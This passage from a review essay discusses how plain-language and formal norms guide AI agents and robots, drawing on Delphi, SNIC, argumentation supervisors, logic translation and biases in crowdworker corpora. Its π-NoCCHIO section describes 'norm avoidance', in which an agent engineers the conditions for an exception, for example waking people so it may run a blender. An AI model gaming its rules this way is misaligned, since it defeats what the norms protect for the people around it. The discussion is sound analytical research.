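| Qwen-2.5 7B | 54.1 | 43.4 | 67.7 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | 44.8 | 45.1 | 80.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.6 | 51.4 | 93.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 57.0 | 59.6 | 99.6 |

The formal version listed every object and its properties, which removed any doubt about what was in the scene. It barely changed the average score, and the smallest Llama model did much worse with it. Listing the norms raised the average from about 44% to 70.5%, and GPT-4.1 made hardly any mistakes with the list. Abrams and colleagues conclude that the models lacked knowledge of the norms but could follow them when they were listed.

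The human answers suggest a different explanation for part of the gain. Across the 51 original scenes, people chose the expected object and nothing else only about half the time. Eleven of the models averaged 53% on the same scenes without any norms. The figures aren't directly comparable, because people could tick several objects, but they give little reason to think the models had much less knowledge than people did. The list may mainly have helped the models pick out which of several reasonable readings the researchers had in mind. This would still be a good reason to write norms down, since a robot can't use common sense to work out which reading a particular household prefers.

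Abrams and colleagues report that models had particular trouble with norms that were implicit, underspecified or in conflict. People also found some of these cases hard. They chose only the expected object 59% of the time when the norm was to serve with clean items, 41% when it was a general duty to deal with hazards, and 37% and 31% in the two kinds of conflict. Models that were better at choosing clean cooking tools also tended to be worse at putting hazards before dirty items, as if they favored one kind of object regardless of the norm. With only a dozen models, this pattern could be a coincidence.

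GPT-4.1's near-perfect score doesn't show that it can resolve conflicts between norms, because the list stated which norm takes priority. RoTs have no such ranking. SNIC is also a small, closed world, with 46 kinds of object and seven explicit properties, such as "clean" and "dirty". A short program that applied the researchers' own rules to the formal version would get every scene right. In a world that small, formal rules are still less brittle, and the scores of most models in the table show how much accuracy a designer could lose by using English instead.

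### A different place to break

Outside such a world, plain-language norms do remove one weakness, since a rule no longer fails merely because its author had no symbol for a leaf blower. Most of the remaining brittleness is now in the model that interprets the rule. The sentence about the blender doesn't mention the travellers, so whether they count as an exception depends on the model, whose answer may change with who tells the story or where the instructions appear.

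Relying on an interpreter is often worthwhile because a better one can apply thousands of plain-language norms more accurately without anyone rewriting them, whereas a formal rule with a missing exception stays wrong until someone edits it. GPT-4 handled most of the reworded scenarios that GPT-3 had failed, and GPT-4.1 applied SNIC's list far more reliably than the small models did.

But a formal rule fails in the same way every time, so an engineer who finds the fault can fix it and check the repair. An interpreter's mistake may disappear when the engineer rephrases the case to investigate it, then return when the owner describes the kitchen in different words. Replacing the interpreter also changes what every norm means in practice, even though the text stays the same. An owner who reviewed the blender norm last year and has since installed a newer interpreter would have to test again whether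 the norm covers 5:40.

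## Can plain-language norms be combined with formal logic?

Researchers have combined logic with ordinary language to try to get both the predictability of formulas and the broad scope of plain sentences. Some have a trained model judge situations described in words, then use logic to reconcile conflicting judgments. Others translate written norms into logic so that a program can check whether an agent complied.

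### Reconciling a model's judgments

Delphi sometimes made mistakes that people rarely make, especially on unusual questions such as whether genocide is acceptable if it creates jobs. A person can weigh the jobs against the deaths, but Delphi answers in one step. Jiang and colleagues therefore built Delphi-Hybrid, which breaks a question up and compares the answers. For "shooting a bear to save your child", it works like this:

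1. GPT-3 paraphrases the event, for example as "defending your child by shooting a bear", and filters remove paraphrases that change the meaning.
2. A parser splits the event into "shooting a bear" and "save your child".
3. Delphi judges the event, the paraphrases and the parts.
4. A program applies ten moral rules, which add verdicts of their own.
5. The program links every pair of verdicts that conflict.
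6. An optimiser looks for the most consistent set of verdicts, and the majority within that set decides the answer.

The ten rules come from the philosopher Bernard Gert, who tried to describe the moral system that most thoughtful people implicitly use. They include "do not kill" and "do not cause pain". To apply them, the program uses COMET, a language model trained on common-sense knowledge, to list an event's likely causes and effects. In the bear example, these include killing a bear, wanting protection and seeming brave. The program then counts the morally important words in COMET's output. If these words point more strongly to protecting life than to killing, one rule gives the verdict "neutral".

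Two verdicts can conflict in three ways: they differ when they concern the same moral concept and should match (identity), one should follow from the other but doesn't (entailment), or they can't both stand (contradiction). Jiang and colleagues call the network of verdicts and conflicts a moral constraint graph.

Choosing which verdicts to keep is a maximum satisfiability problem. Ordinary satisfiability asks whether a set of conditions can all be true together. Maximum satisfiability accepts that they may not be, and looks for the choice that satisfies as many as possible, counting important ones more heavily. Delphi-Hybrid maximises

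score = Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ xᵢⱼ, where xᵢⱼ ≤ 2 − xᵢ − xⱼ

Here xᵢ is 1 if the system keeps verdict *i* and 0 if it drops the verdict, and wᵢ is the verdict's weight. For each conflicting pair, xᵢⱼ is 1 if the system drops at least one of the two verdicts and 0 if it keeps both. The score is therefore the total weight of the verdicts the system keeps, plus one point for each conflict it removes.

Jiang and colleagues show nine verdicts for the bear:

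| Verdict on | Source | Answer | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shooting a bear to save your child | Delphi | negative | 3 |
| Defending your child by shooting a bear | Delphi | neutral | 3 |
| Shooting a bear | Delphi | negative | 1 |
| Save your child | Delphi | positive | 1 |
| Killing, version A | rule | negative | 1 |
| Killing, version B | rule | neutral | 1 |
| Obeying the law | rule | neutral | 1 |
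| Causing pain | rule | neutral | 1 |
| Overall moral tone | rule | neutral | 1 |

The following calculation uses these verdicts and weights, but its conflicts are invented to keep it short. Suppose there are seven conflicts: Delphi's negative verdict on the whole event conflicts with each of the five neutral verdicts, and version A of the killing rule conflicts with both version B and the paraphrase.

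- Keeping everything scores 13 for the verdicts and 0 for conflicts, a total of 13.
- Dropping the five neutral verdicts scores 6 + 7 = 13.
- Dropping only Delphi's verdict on the whole event scores 10 + 5 = 15.
- Dropping that verdict and version A of the killing rule scores 9 + 7 = 16.

No other choice beats 16. Five of the seven remaining verdicts are neutral, so the answer is "neutral", the same answer Jiang and colleagues report. Delphi had called *killing* a bear to save a child okay but judged *shooting* one negatively, and the paraphrase helped correct this sensitivity to wording.

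A simple majority of all nine verdicts would also have been neutral, so in this example the optimisation mainly identifies the outliers. The rules' votes are also somewhat questionable. The rule about obeying the law presumably returned "neutral" because it found no lawbreaking, which is little evidence that shooting the bear is acceptable. Some rules also count more than once, because engineers wrote several versions of them and each version gets a vote.

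Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi-Hybrid on morally charged questions from Delphi's visitors that were difficult for Delphi. The hybrid was 3.7% more accurate than Delphi on these adversarial cases and 2.0% less accurate on ordinary items from the Commonsense Norm Bank. If both figures are percentage points, the hybrid gives more correct answers overall only when more than about 35% of the questions are adversarial. It may still be the better choice, because approving of genocide is a far worse error than misjudging table manners. But it is easier to improve on Delphi when the test questions were chosen partly because they were difficult for Delphi.

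Delphi-Hybrid mainly restores one of the four properties of inspectability, tracing. A reader can follow the answer about the bear back to particular verdicts and see which ones the system discarded. Developers can also edit the rules or replace Gert's list with another. However, the trace includes only Delphi's verdict that shooting a bear is wrong, not the crowdworkers' judgments that produced it. The readable rule "do not kill" also stands for a procedure that counts words, so changing the rule's effect requires changing the procedure.

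### Norms with reasons for their exceptions

Delphi-Hybrid can discard a verdict, but it has nowhere to record why a norm doesn't apply. Alcaraz argues that an agent needs an explicit structure containing norms, the reasons that cancel them, and the reasons that reinstate them. People often agree on a norm and disagree about its exceptions. If a system learns a norm and its circumstances as one unit, nobody can change an exception without retraining the whole system.

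Alcaraz's system, π-NoCCHIO, has a supervisor that uses formal argumentation, a branch of logic in which arguments attack one another. Each interested party supplies arguments. In Alcaraz's example, an autonomous taxi must follow the norm that vehicles may not stop on the road, and the parties are the taxi company and the police:

- "The vehicle is a taxi" (company) attacks the norm.
- "The taxi is out of service" (company) attacks the exception for taxis.
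- "There is a parking spot nearby" (police) attacks the exception for taxis.
- "This is a high-speed road" (police) attacks the exception for taxis.

At each step, the supervisor keeps only the arguments whose conditions hold. It accepts every argument that nothing attacks, rejects whatever the accepted arguments attack, and repeats this until nothing changes. Suppose a working taxi stops on a city street beside an almost empty car park. Nothing attacks the argument about parking, so the supervisor accepts it. The supervisor then rejects the exception for taxis, which the parking argument attacks, so the norm applies again and the taxi has broken it.

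The blender norm fits this structure well. "Everyone in the flat is awake" would attack the norm, and "a baby is asleep next door" would attack that exception. If two parties' arguments attack each other, a ranking of the parties determines which argument prevails. If the ranking doesn't settle the dispute, the supervisor treats the norm as not applying, and the agent is free to act.

The supervisor's verdicts train a reinforcement learning agent, which keeps separate estimates of future reward and future violations. It first finds the actions with the fewest expected violations, then picks the most rewarding of these. In one example, stopping on the road for a passenger earns 100 points and driving at 70 km/h earns 80, but each breaks a norm. Driving to the parking spot earns 60 points at 50 km/h and 40 at 30 km/h, and neither speed breaks a norm, so the agent drives there at 50 km/h. This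 avoids the weakness of reward shaping, because a higher reward cannot outweigh an additional expected violation.

Alcaraz tested the system in a ten-by-ten grid with three norms, and the agent learned to avoid violations while earning close to the best possible reward. The test shows that the parts work together, but the world was tiny and its designer wrote the arguments by hand. Alcaraz says that the system provides no formal guarantees about the agent's behaviour.

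After an accident, an investigator can rerun the arguments to find out which norms applied and why. This explains the supervisor's verdict on an action, but not necessarily why the agent chose it, since the choice comes from the agent's learned estimates.

Explicit exceptions also create a new way to cheat, which Alcaraz calls norm avoidance. If a taxi agent may break the speed limit when it is late, it could learn to delay until it is late. A household robot that may run the blender only when everyone is awake could wake people up so that it can run it. Alcaraz proposes ways to reduce the problem but knows of no method that rules it out.

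### Finding norms and exceptions in data

Someone has to supply all these arguments, and taxi passengers are unlikely to do it by drawing a graph. Alcaraz therefore reviewed about 35 methods of norm mining, which extract norms from observed behaviour or from documents. Some count how often agents do something, some look for actions that others punish, and some search contracts and laws for words like "must". One tool extracted norms from programmers' bug reports with a precision of 0.73 and a recall of 0.74, which means that about a quarter of what it extracted was wrong and it missed about a quarter of the norms.

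The review found that methods based on watching others have trouble learning prohibitions. If everyone obeys a ban, there are no violations to observe, and a robot that has never heard a blender at 5am can't easily tell whether a norm forbids it or nobody has happened to use one. Some methods also can't distinguish one person's habits from a group's norms. Norm corpora avoid the first problem because crowdworkers can write down what people shouldn't do, although a single worker's rule may still be a personal opinion.

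None of this finds the exceptions, so Alcaraz wrote an algorithm called ARIA to extract them. ARIA takes as input a table in which each row describes a situation and records a decision. Every value in the table, such as "crossing legally = yes", is a possible argument. The search starts with a graph containing only the decision, adds attacks one at a time, and favours graphs that make fewer wrong predictions. If two graphs make the same number of errors, it chooses the one with fewer attacks.

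On six standard datasets, ARIA averaged 91.5% accuracy, compared with 89.5% for a common type of classifier. But this lead comes entirely from one dataset on heart disease, where the classifier scored only 57.8%. On the other five, the classifier averaged 95.9% and ARIA 93.9%. Losing two points of accuracy is reasonable in exchange for a graph that people can read.

These datasets cover subjects such as congressional votes, tumours and wine, so they offer little evidence about social norms. Alcaraz also used 200 decisions from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare in an accident. ARIA's graph correctly predicted 98.4% of the test decisions. It ranked saving two people crossing legally above saving five crossing illegally, if the number of children was the same. Many readers will object to this ranking, which they can see explicitly in the graph.

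ARIA can't take a rule of thumb as input because it needs situations already divided into attributes. NormBank's entries are closer to this form because they consist of conditions and a label, but someone would first have to standardise the many conditions that workers typed in their own words.

### Translating sentences into logic

A more direct way to use a norm corpus is to have a language model translate its sentences. Defeasible deontic logic suits this task because it handles obligations, permissions and prohibitions as well as exceptions. The blender norm and the travellers' exception could look like this:

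r₁: fiveAM ⇒ [F] blenderOn

r₂: fiveAM, everyoneAwake ⇒ [P] blenderOn

r₂ > r₁

[F] means "forbidden" and [P] means "permitted". If everyone is awake at 5am, both rules apply and the last line gives r₂ priority. Otherwise only r₁ applies. Unlike the temporal-logic formula, this version doesn't forbid the travellers' smoothie.

Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, used language models to translate an Australian consumer code for telephone companies into defeasible deontic logic. They report that an experienced human coder manages only four or five pages a day. They checked each translation for completeness, syntax, meaning, the choice between [O] (obligatory), [P] (permitted) and [F] (forbidden), the conditions, and the names of the propositions.

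One provision forbids companies to close a complaint except in certain cases. A model translated the exceptions as four permissions and left out the prohibition, which is like writing r₂ without r₁. Other translations joined conditions with "and" where the law meant "or", added needless conditions, or invented facts. With an early prompt, a model also turned permission to close a complaint into a duty, but this error disappeared after the prompt was improved. Even with randomness set to zero, the models didn't always give the same translation twice.

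A translator would have to name propositions consistently across all 292,000 rules of thumb in Social Chemistry 101. A program treats *neighbourAsleep* and *neighbourSleeping* as unrelated, so it won't connect a norm that uses one name with an exception that uses the other.

*PolicyKG* (2026) tested one part of the task on 443 rules from institutional policies. Mistral 7B, a small language model, correctly identified whether a rule was an obligation, a permission or a prohibition 86.9% of the time. It mistook 22 of the 75 permissions for obligations, largely because "may" can express either permission or possibility. A simple word-counting classifier trained on labelled rules of the same kind did better, at 90.3%. Larger language models would probably do better than Mistral, but identifying a rule's type is easier than translating the whole rule into formal logic.

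Policies and laws use "must" and "may" deliberately, but crowdworkers write "it's rude" or "it's understandable", and neither phrase corresponds neatly to an obligation, a permission or a prohibition. Wang, Ike and colleagues (2025) come closer to everyday manners in *Logic-Guided Socially-aware Robot Navigation World Model*. They express social norms for moving among people as logical predicates, and a language model reasons through them step by step. Their robot completed more of its tasks and broke fewer norms, especially in crowds. Navigation is a favourable case, though, because a robot can measure distances and paths much more easily than rudeness.

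Ethical arguments are harder to translate than single rules. In *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026) collected 103 arguments, many about medical ethics. In one, a patient confused by a high fever refuses a simple, life-saving treatment, and the argument concludes that doctors should treat the patient anyway. A language model translated each argument into logic, and the theorem prover Isabelle checked whether the conclusion followed. If the proof failed, the model received the failed step and could revise the argument up to three times.

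The best combination, GPT-4o with a simple deontic logic called KD, produced a valid argument in 77.67% of cases. Ordinary first-order logic produced fewer valid arguments, and the more elaborate deontic logics caused more syntax errors. The success rate measures whether the final argument passed the prover, not whether the formulas matched the English. A model can repair a failed proof by adding the premise it needs, and the prover cannot check whether the original author would accept that premise.

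### What a proof guarantees when the translation may be wrong

*Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes LIMP, a system that translates instructions for a robot into temporal logic and builds a plan to satisfy the formula. The plan is guaranteed to be correct only if the formula expresses what the user meant, the system has matched the words to the right objects, and the robot's actions work as modelled. If such a system translated a norm about sleeping neighbours as "no blender at 5am", it could prove that a plan to run the blender at noon complied, even though the noise could wake a neighbour who works nights.

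Small error rates also add up. If a translator identified each rule's type correctly 86.9% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get the types of all ten rules in a set of household norms right only about a quarter of the time. A proof that the robot obeyed all ten formulas would then usually include at least one formula of the wrong type.

*ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) tries to give the translation itself a statistical guarantee. Methods of this kind use examples with known answers to limit how often the system is wrong on similar inputs. This suits instructions such as "go to the kitchen, then the hall", for which people can agree on the right formula, better than the blender norm, which has more than one reasonable formula.

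Even a perfect translation can lead to odd conclusions if the logic doesn't match how people reason. In KD, a duty to mail a letter implies a duty to mail it or burn it, so a theorem prover that uses KD will accept this inference. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), a benchmark, marks it as wrong, as most people would.

Translation still has an important advantage over asking a model to interpret the English sentence each time. The model interprets the sentence once, before the robot acts, and that interpretation stays the same until someone changes it. An owner can test the formula on a few cases, such as 5:40, a night worker and the travellers, and correct it if an answer is wrong.

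The drawback is that the fixed vocabulary returns, and with it the problem of the leaf blower. A developer could keep both versions, using the formula when its propositions cover the situation and a language model with the original sentence when they don't. The proof would apply only to decisions made with the formula, and unforeseen cases would still depend on the model's judgment.

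## Whose norms do the corpora record?

Someone has to judge that an act is rude, such as running a blender at 5am, before that norm can become a formula, a sentence or a set of weights. For the main corpora, that person was usually a crowdworker in the United States, and the situation often came from Reddit.

### The people behind the rules

Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, collected what the builders of Delphi's training data had reported about their workers:

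| Dataset | White | Age | At least some college | Middle class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry 101 | 89% | 66% under 40 | 80% | 47% |
| Moral Stories | 77% | 56% under 40 | 89% | 44% |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 82% | average 36 | – | – |

The other two sources, ETHICS and SCRUPLES, did not include such figures. The workers in the table resemble Amazon Mechanical Turk workers in general, who tend to be younger and better educated than the US population, with lower incomes. A smaller share of them are non-white, and a larger share are Democrats.

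The situations are also skewed. Many came from Reddit, and Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Word on Machine Ethics* that its users are younger and more often male than the general population. Mechanical Turk workers supplied the verdicts, and older people are scarce among them too. The letters to Dear Abby may partly make up for this in the situations, but not in the verdicts.

More is known about the 100 workers who labelled the 400 RoTs that have 50 labels each. Fifty-six were women and 44 were men, and only 11 were 50 or older. Eighty-three identified only as white, two only as Black, and two as both. Sixty-four had no children, which is relevant to an RoT such as "It is dramatic to run to the doctor everytime your child feels sick." The public release links each RoT to a worker's number but leaves out these personal details, so Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025) had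 to ask the corpus's creators for them for *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*

### Which workers do language models resemble?

Galarnyk and colleagues used these 400 RoTs to compare 11 language models from 2023 and 2024 with different groups of workers. Like the workers, each model guessed what share of people would agree with each rule, on a scale from 0 for the lowest band to 4 for the highest. The distance between a model and a group on one rule is

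distance = |the group's most common answer − the model's answer|

If most women in the sample chose "75% to 90%" (3) and the model chose "50%" (2), the distance is 1. When two answers tie as the most common, the measure uses their midpoint. A refusal to answer counts as the maximum distance of 4. Averaging these distances over all the rules gives the model's distance from that group. Unlike a simple accuracy score, this measure penalizes small misses less than large ones.

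Nine of the 11 models were closest to workers aged 18 to 29, and the other two to those aged 30 to 39. All 11 were closest to people who had never married and to people without children. Eight were closest to workers earning $75,000 to $100,000, but the other three (GPT-4o and two versions of Gemini) were closest to those earning under $30,000. Five were closest to men and six to women.

Galarnyk and colleagues conclude that the models tend to match younger, wealthier adults. The evidence is fairly consistent for age and weaker for wealth. Some group will always be closest, even if the differences are tiny. Only 15 workers were in the $75,000 to $100,000 band, and if everyone did an equal share of the labelling, about seven or eight of them rated each rule. The format of the question also made a large difference, as adding a short description to each answer raised the average distance between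 the smallest Llama model and all the workers from about 0.8 to about 2.5. Because the question was about other people's opinions, a model that matches workers in their twenties shares their guesses about society but may not share their values.

The workers barely agreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, was −0.03 for the workers and between 0.11 and 0.16 for the models. Alpha can understate agreement when most answers fall into the same one or two bands, as they probably do for rules that sound reasonable. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about the rest of Social Chemistry 101, where a single worker usually estimated how many people would agree with a rule.

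### What Delphi learned from them

Fraser and colleagues tested whether Delphi reflected the outlook of its crowdworkers by adapting three psychological questionnaires into statements it could judge. Its judgments gave more weight to personal autonomy than to community or religion, and more to care and fairness than to loyalty, authority and purity. They supported the view that everyone's welfare counts equally, but not the view that a greater good can justify harming one person. In earlier studies of people, this pattern was typical of young, liberal, well-educated Westerners.

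The match was imperfect. People who base their morality on autonomy and harm tend to accept acts that are disgusting but hurt nobody, but Delphi condemned all five examples, including a family eating its dog after a car killed it. It also condemned 11 of 16 harmless breaches of convention, such as putting ketchup on a Caesar salad. People had rated these breaches 0.2 on average, on a wrongness scale from 0 to 4.

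Rystrøm (2023), in *Apolitical Intelligence?*, compared Delphi's answers on social issues with those of visitors to ISideWith, a website that matches Americans to political parties. Rystrøm turned the site's questions into statements, had another model paraphrase them, and scored Delphi's match with each party as

alignment = 1 − |share of the party saying yes − Delphi's probability of yes|

Delphi's alignment with Democrats was 0.11 higher than with ISideWith's users as a whole, and its alignment with Republicans was 0.14 lower. The site's visitors aren't a representative sample, but a gap of 0.25 between the two main parties is large.

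Some of the Democrats' advantage may come from Delphi's confidence. If Delphi gives "yes" a probability near 100%, and 90% of Democrats but only 60% of all users agree, the Democrats will match it far better because they are less divided. This can't easily explain the Republicans' low score, though, since a united party also matches a confident model well when both favor the same answer.

The same audit tested whether Delphi was less certain about divisive subjects. For a yes/no question, Rystrøm measured controversy as four times the share saying yes times the share saying no. An even split scores 1, and a split of 90% to 10% scores 0.36. Delphi's uncertainty had no detectable relation to this score, and most of its answers were confident whether or not Americans agreed with one another. Fraser and colleagues report that an early version of Delphi answered "It's murder" to "Aborting a baby",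 and a later one answered "It's acceptable". Neither answer indicated how divided Americans were. In a 2021 poll, 59% thought abortion should be legal in all or most cases and 39% thought it should be illegal in all or most.

Jiang and colleagues tested for prejudice more directly, using statements about human rights. They combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 kinds of people to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property", and counted an error whenever the model disagreed with one. The original Delphi had an error rate of 1.3%, which the retrained Delphi+ cut to 0.7%. The original's error rate was 6.07% for groups defined by wealth or class, 2.96% for continent of origin, and zero for gender and sexual orientation.

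Some of these errors may come from ambiguous wording in the test. "Have the right" can describe a country's laws or conditions as well as make a moral claim, and people in North Korea do lack many of the listed rights in practice. When the researchers changed the wording to "should have the right", Delphi's error rate fell to 0.2%, and this change removed more errors than the retraining did. A low error rate on this test is only mildly reassuring, because the declaration's statements are among the least disputed moral claims.

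Delphi's accuracy on other countries' norms was patchy. It correctly labelled greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek "normal" in France and "rude" in Vietnam. But it labelled eating with the left hand in India "normal", although many people there consider it unclean and offensive.

### Is a verdict ever only a description?

Better sampling would reduce these skews, but *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022) argues that the project would be misguided even with a perfect sample.

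Talat and colleagues (2021) object first that the data mix different kinds of judgment. Delphi called drinking soy milk "bad" for someone with a soy allergy, which is a matter of health. It answered "you shouldn't" both to a Mormon drinking coffee and to a pregnant woman drinking coffee, giving a religious rule and medical advice the same verdict. The medical advice was also questionable. Talat and colleagues note that Delphi's creators had marked it as approximately correct, although the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists accepts moderate coffee drinking in pregnancy.

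Their second objection is to averaging. When a crowd guesses the weight of an ox, the average can be very accurate, because the ox has a true weight and the errors tend to cancel out. Talat and colleagues argue that moral questions have no measurable answer, so the average shows only what is popular. In parts of Europe, most people hold prejudiced views of Roma people, and a model trained on their judgments could learn the same prejudice. Dissenting minorities have often improved their societies' morals, as with slavery, but an average gives them little weight.

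The third and most fundamental objection is that Delphi presents the workers' opinions as moral verdicts. If a model perfectly predicted how the workers would judge any situation, it would be a kind of opinion poll, and researchers could check it against ordinary surveys. But Delphi answers a user with "it's wrong" and doesn't mention the workers. Talat and colleagues argue that such a verdict ranks one way of acting above another and so prescribes conduct, whatever its creators intended. A guide to conduct contradicts itself if it contains the conflicting opinions that are normal in a survey. Someone who objects to the verdict also has nobody to argue with, because no individual worker holds the position and the model can't be held responsible for it.

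Delphi's creators replied to several of these points in their final account, published in 2025. They describe the Norm Bank as a record of particular people's judgments, which they don't necessarily endorse, and say that Delphi isn't ready to be an authority on how to live. They prefer learning from many people's judgments because it leaves less room for the researchers' own values. They also cite psychologists who doubt that any coherent line separates moral norms from social conventions.

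Jiang and colleagues appeal to the philosopher John Rawls to support their method. In 1951, Rawls proposed looking for the principles behind people's judgments of many particular cases. He later argued that this wasn't enough, because people can share a prejudice. When common judgments conflict with principles of justice, he thought we should sometimes revise the judgments and sometimes the principles. Jiang and colleagues see Delphi as the first half of this process and offer Delphi+ and Delphi-Hybrid, which adds moral rules, as early attempts at the second.

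The reply about conventions is reasonable for much of the data. It's hard to say whether talking loudly in a library is immoral or just bad manners, and a robot should avoid it either way. But advice about soy allergies concerns neither morality nor manners, and Social Chemistry 101 had a separate category for advice. The dataset's category labels were unreliable, as the workers' disagreements about making dinner showed, but the Norm Bank discarded them altogether.

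Rawls's 1951 procedure supports the corpus less than it seems to, because it relied on competent judges who had considered each case carefully, whereas many of the corpus's verdicts came from one paid worker reading one sentence. Working from both people's judgments and moral principles is a better answer to shared prejudice, but it gives up some of the claimed neutrality. The researchers made sensible value judgments when they chose human rights as the standard, counted every disagreement with it as an error, and selected the questions for Delphi+. In effect, Jiang and colleagues accept that a description of what people think needs correcting before anyone relies on it.

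The defence that Delphi only describes people's judgments is weakest when someone uses the model to control behaviour. Jiang and colleagues themselves list guiding game-playing agents and making chatbots safer among its benefits. If an agent is built to avoid whatever Delphi labels bad, a prediction about crowdworkers' judgments becomes a rule. Fraser and colleagues ask what a machine should do when 70% of annotators think an action is right and 30% think it's wrong, which can't be decided from the percentages alone. In the Moral Machine experiment on self-driving cars, most people thought it preferable for a car to hit overweight people rather than athletes, but hardly anyone would want a manufacturer to program cars that way.

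For everyday manners, though, the gap between description and prescription is much narrower than in these examples. Running a blender at 5am is rude largely because the neighbours mind. People's expectations are therefore a good reason for a household robot to behave in a certain way, though not always a sufficient one. The critique by Talat and colleagues applies much more strongly to verdicts on abortion or the treatment of Roma people than to verdicts on kitchen noise, and the Norm Bank contains both kinds.

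NormBank avoids part of the problem by labelling behaviour "expected" or "unexpected" instead of good or bad. Readers can ask who expects it, and a person can accept that earrings on a man are unexpected in some churches without disapproving of them. The released data loses much of this advantage by using the word "taboo". Whatever the label, a robot that avoided everything unexpected would enforce the expectation.

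Changing the wording would address more of the critique. Readers can check a claim like "Most of the American crowdworkers we asked called this rude", and people in Delhi or over 70 can see from it that people like them may not have been asked. Social Chemistry 101 could support such a sentence for the 400 rules of thumb that have 50 labels each. For most of the others, accurate wording would begin "One American crowdworker thought that most people…".

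### Norms from more countries

Newer collections cover many countries, and residents sometimes check the entries. *Cultural Compass* (Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) proposes labelling each norm by where and in what situation it applies, whether it concerns behaviour, belief or language, and whether law or informal pressure enforces it. It also separates norms between people from norms between a person and an AI system. A rule against asking about someone's wealth could apply to both, but a rule about restaurant manners applies only between people.

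One label marks whether a norm describes a practice or prescribes it, a distinction disputed between Talat and colleagues and Delphi's creators. The label depends on the norm's wording, which is a poor guide. Cheng and colleagues label a norm from Singapore as descriptive, although it says that one "must always" address the eldest person in a household politely. They label a norm from Chile, which says that arriving slightly late to social gatherings is acceptable, as both descriptive and prescriptive.

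Cheng and colleagues then used the scheme to test three chatbots on norms from NormAd. For each norm, they generated 40 prompts that varied the user's purpose, whether the prompt invited a violation, and whether it named the country. One language model picked out the relevant norms, and another judged whether the chatbot's answer broke them. When the prompts didn't name a country, violation rates for norms between people were 22% for Gemini 2 Flash, 15% for GPT-4o and 4% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All three broke fewer norms from Western countries such as the United States and Sweden than from China and South Korea. Cheng and colleagues present these figures as a demonstration and say that human experts still need to validate the judgments. If the judging model is unreliable on Korean manners, for example, the measured gap between countries could be larger or smaller than the true one.

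In *NORMVIZ*, Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2026) turned written norms from 16 countries into 3,272 pairs of images that differ in one culturally important detail. For example, a plate with three koi fish is a fine gift in Japan, but a plate with four is offensive because the word for "four" sounds like the word for "death". Three people from the relevant country judged each pair. The researchers removed candidate pairs with poor images, no majority verdict or the same label for both images, which left about 39%.

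Models had to correctly classify both images in a pair as following a norm, violating one, or neither. Random guessing would succeed on about 11% of pairs. The best model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, scored 25.3%, and models generally did worst on countries in sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and Southeast Asia. Replacing the images with written descriptions raised the best score to 45.3%, so poor vision was only part of the difficulty.

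Extra training helped unevenly. Yerukola and colleagues generated 64,000 images from norms that other researchers had extracted from the web, and trained a small Qwen model on them. Its overall score rose from 14.9% to 27.7%, with gains of 15 to 25 points in the regions where models had been weakest, but its score for Argentina fell by 11.5 points. An average improvement can hide a loss for one country, just as Delphi's overall error rate hid its errors about poor people.

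Adding countries doesn't remove the problem of representation. Yerukola and colleagues recruited 212 people online for 16 countries, about 13 per country. They acknowledge that norms vary within a country and that they use national borders as a practical substitute for culture. An Indian collection built this way would probably record the left-hand norm correctly, but it could still miss differences between regions, religions and generations. The local judges also checked norms from existing collections instead of writing their own, so they could reject false norms but not add missing ones.

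### Norms with a date on them

Social Chemistry 101's workers wrote their rules between November 2019 and May 2020. The COVID-19 pandemic began during those months, and in many places offering a handshake went from polite to inconsiderate within weeks. Eriksson and colleagues found that everyday norms have become more permissive, so some of the recorded rules are probably too strict now.

Little research seems to have measured how quickly recorded norms go out of date. Galarnyk and colleagues list the time between the workers' answers and the August 2024 model tests as a limitation, but their design can't separate the effect of time from other differences between workers and models. Changed norms could also explain some of the disagreement that Rai and colleagues found between RoTs and new raters, but their study can't separate this from other possible causes.

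The 400 RoTs with 50 labels each would be the best starting point for a proper test. Researchers could put the same questions to a new group with a similar mix of ages and backgrounds and compare the answers. A different answer today to an RoT with only one label would show almost nothing, since two workers on the same afternoon in 2020 might have disagreed just as much.

Some labels go out of date at a clearer point. One of the 400 RoTs is "It's okay to have an abortion." A worker who marked this as legal in 2020 was broadly right across the United States. After the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, the label became wrong in several states. The legality field doesn't record a date, so a program would still treat the label as current.

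### Is bias easier to find in text than in weights?

A search of the written norms can find a biased entry. To find a prejudice in Delphi's weights, a critic has to guess which questions will reveal it and then work out whether the answers form a pattern. The written norms can also help locate the cause of a bias. Jiang and colleagues attribute some of Delphi's remaining errors about homeless people and North Koreans to biases in its data. If a search of the Norm Bank found few hostile judgments about these groups, the more likely source would be the web text on which the underlying model was first trained.

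Much of the evidence of bias came from questioning the model rather than reading the corpus. The human rights test applied the same 38 questions to 213 kinds of people, which made it easy to see that Delphi did worse on poverty than on gender. Finding this by reading 1.7 million separate judgments would have been slow, and the pattern might not have been visible in any single entry. The political lean is even harder to see in the text, because each rule may be reasonable and the skew may lie in which rules people thought to write.

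Missing norms are the hardest to find by either method. Delphi probably made its mistake about eating in India because its American workers had little reason to mention the left hand, and a search of the corpus can't return a rule that nobody wrote. A count of entries by country would at least show where the gaps are likely to be. To fill them, corpus builders would need to ask people in those countries which norms are missing, as well as whether the existing ones are correct.

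## Do current models still need crowd-written norms?

Forbes and colleagues collected norms because the language models of 2020 didn't reliably capture them. Current models, trained on text from a huge number of people, capture many of them. Some researchers therefore see a language model as a "distilled form of crowdsourcing", an idea that *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* discusses. If they are right, paying crowdworkers to write down common manners may now be mostly unnecessary.

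### Predicting what Americans find appropriate

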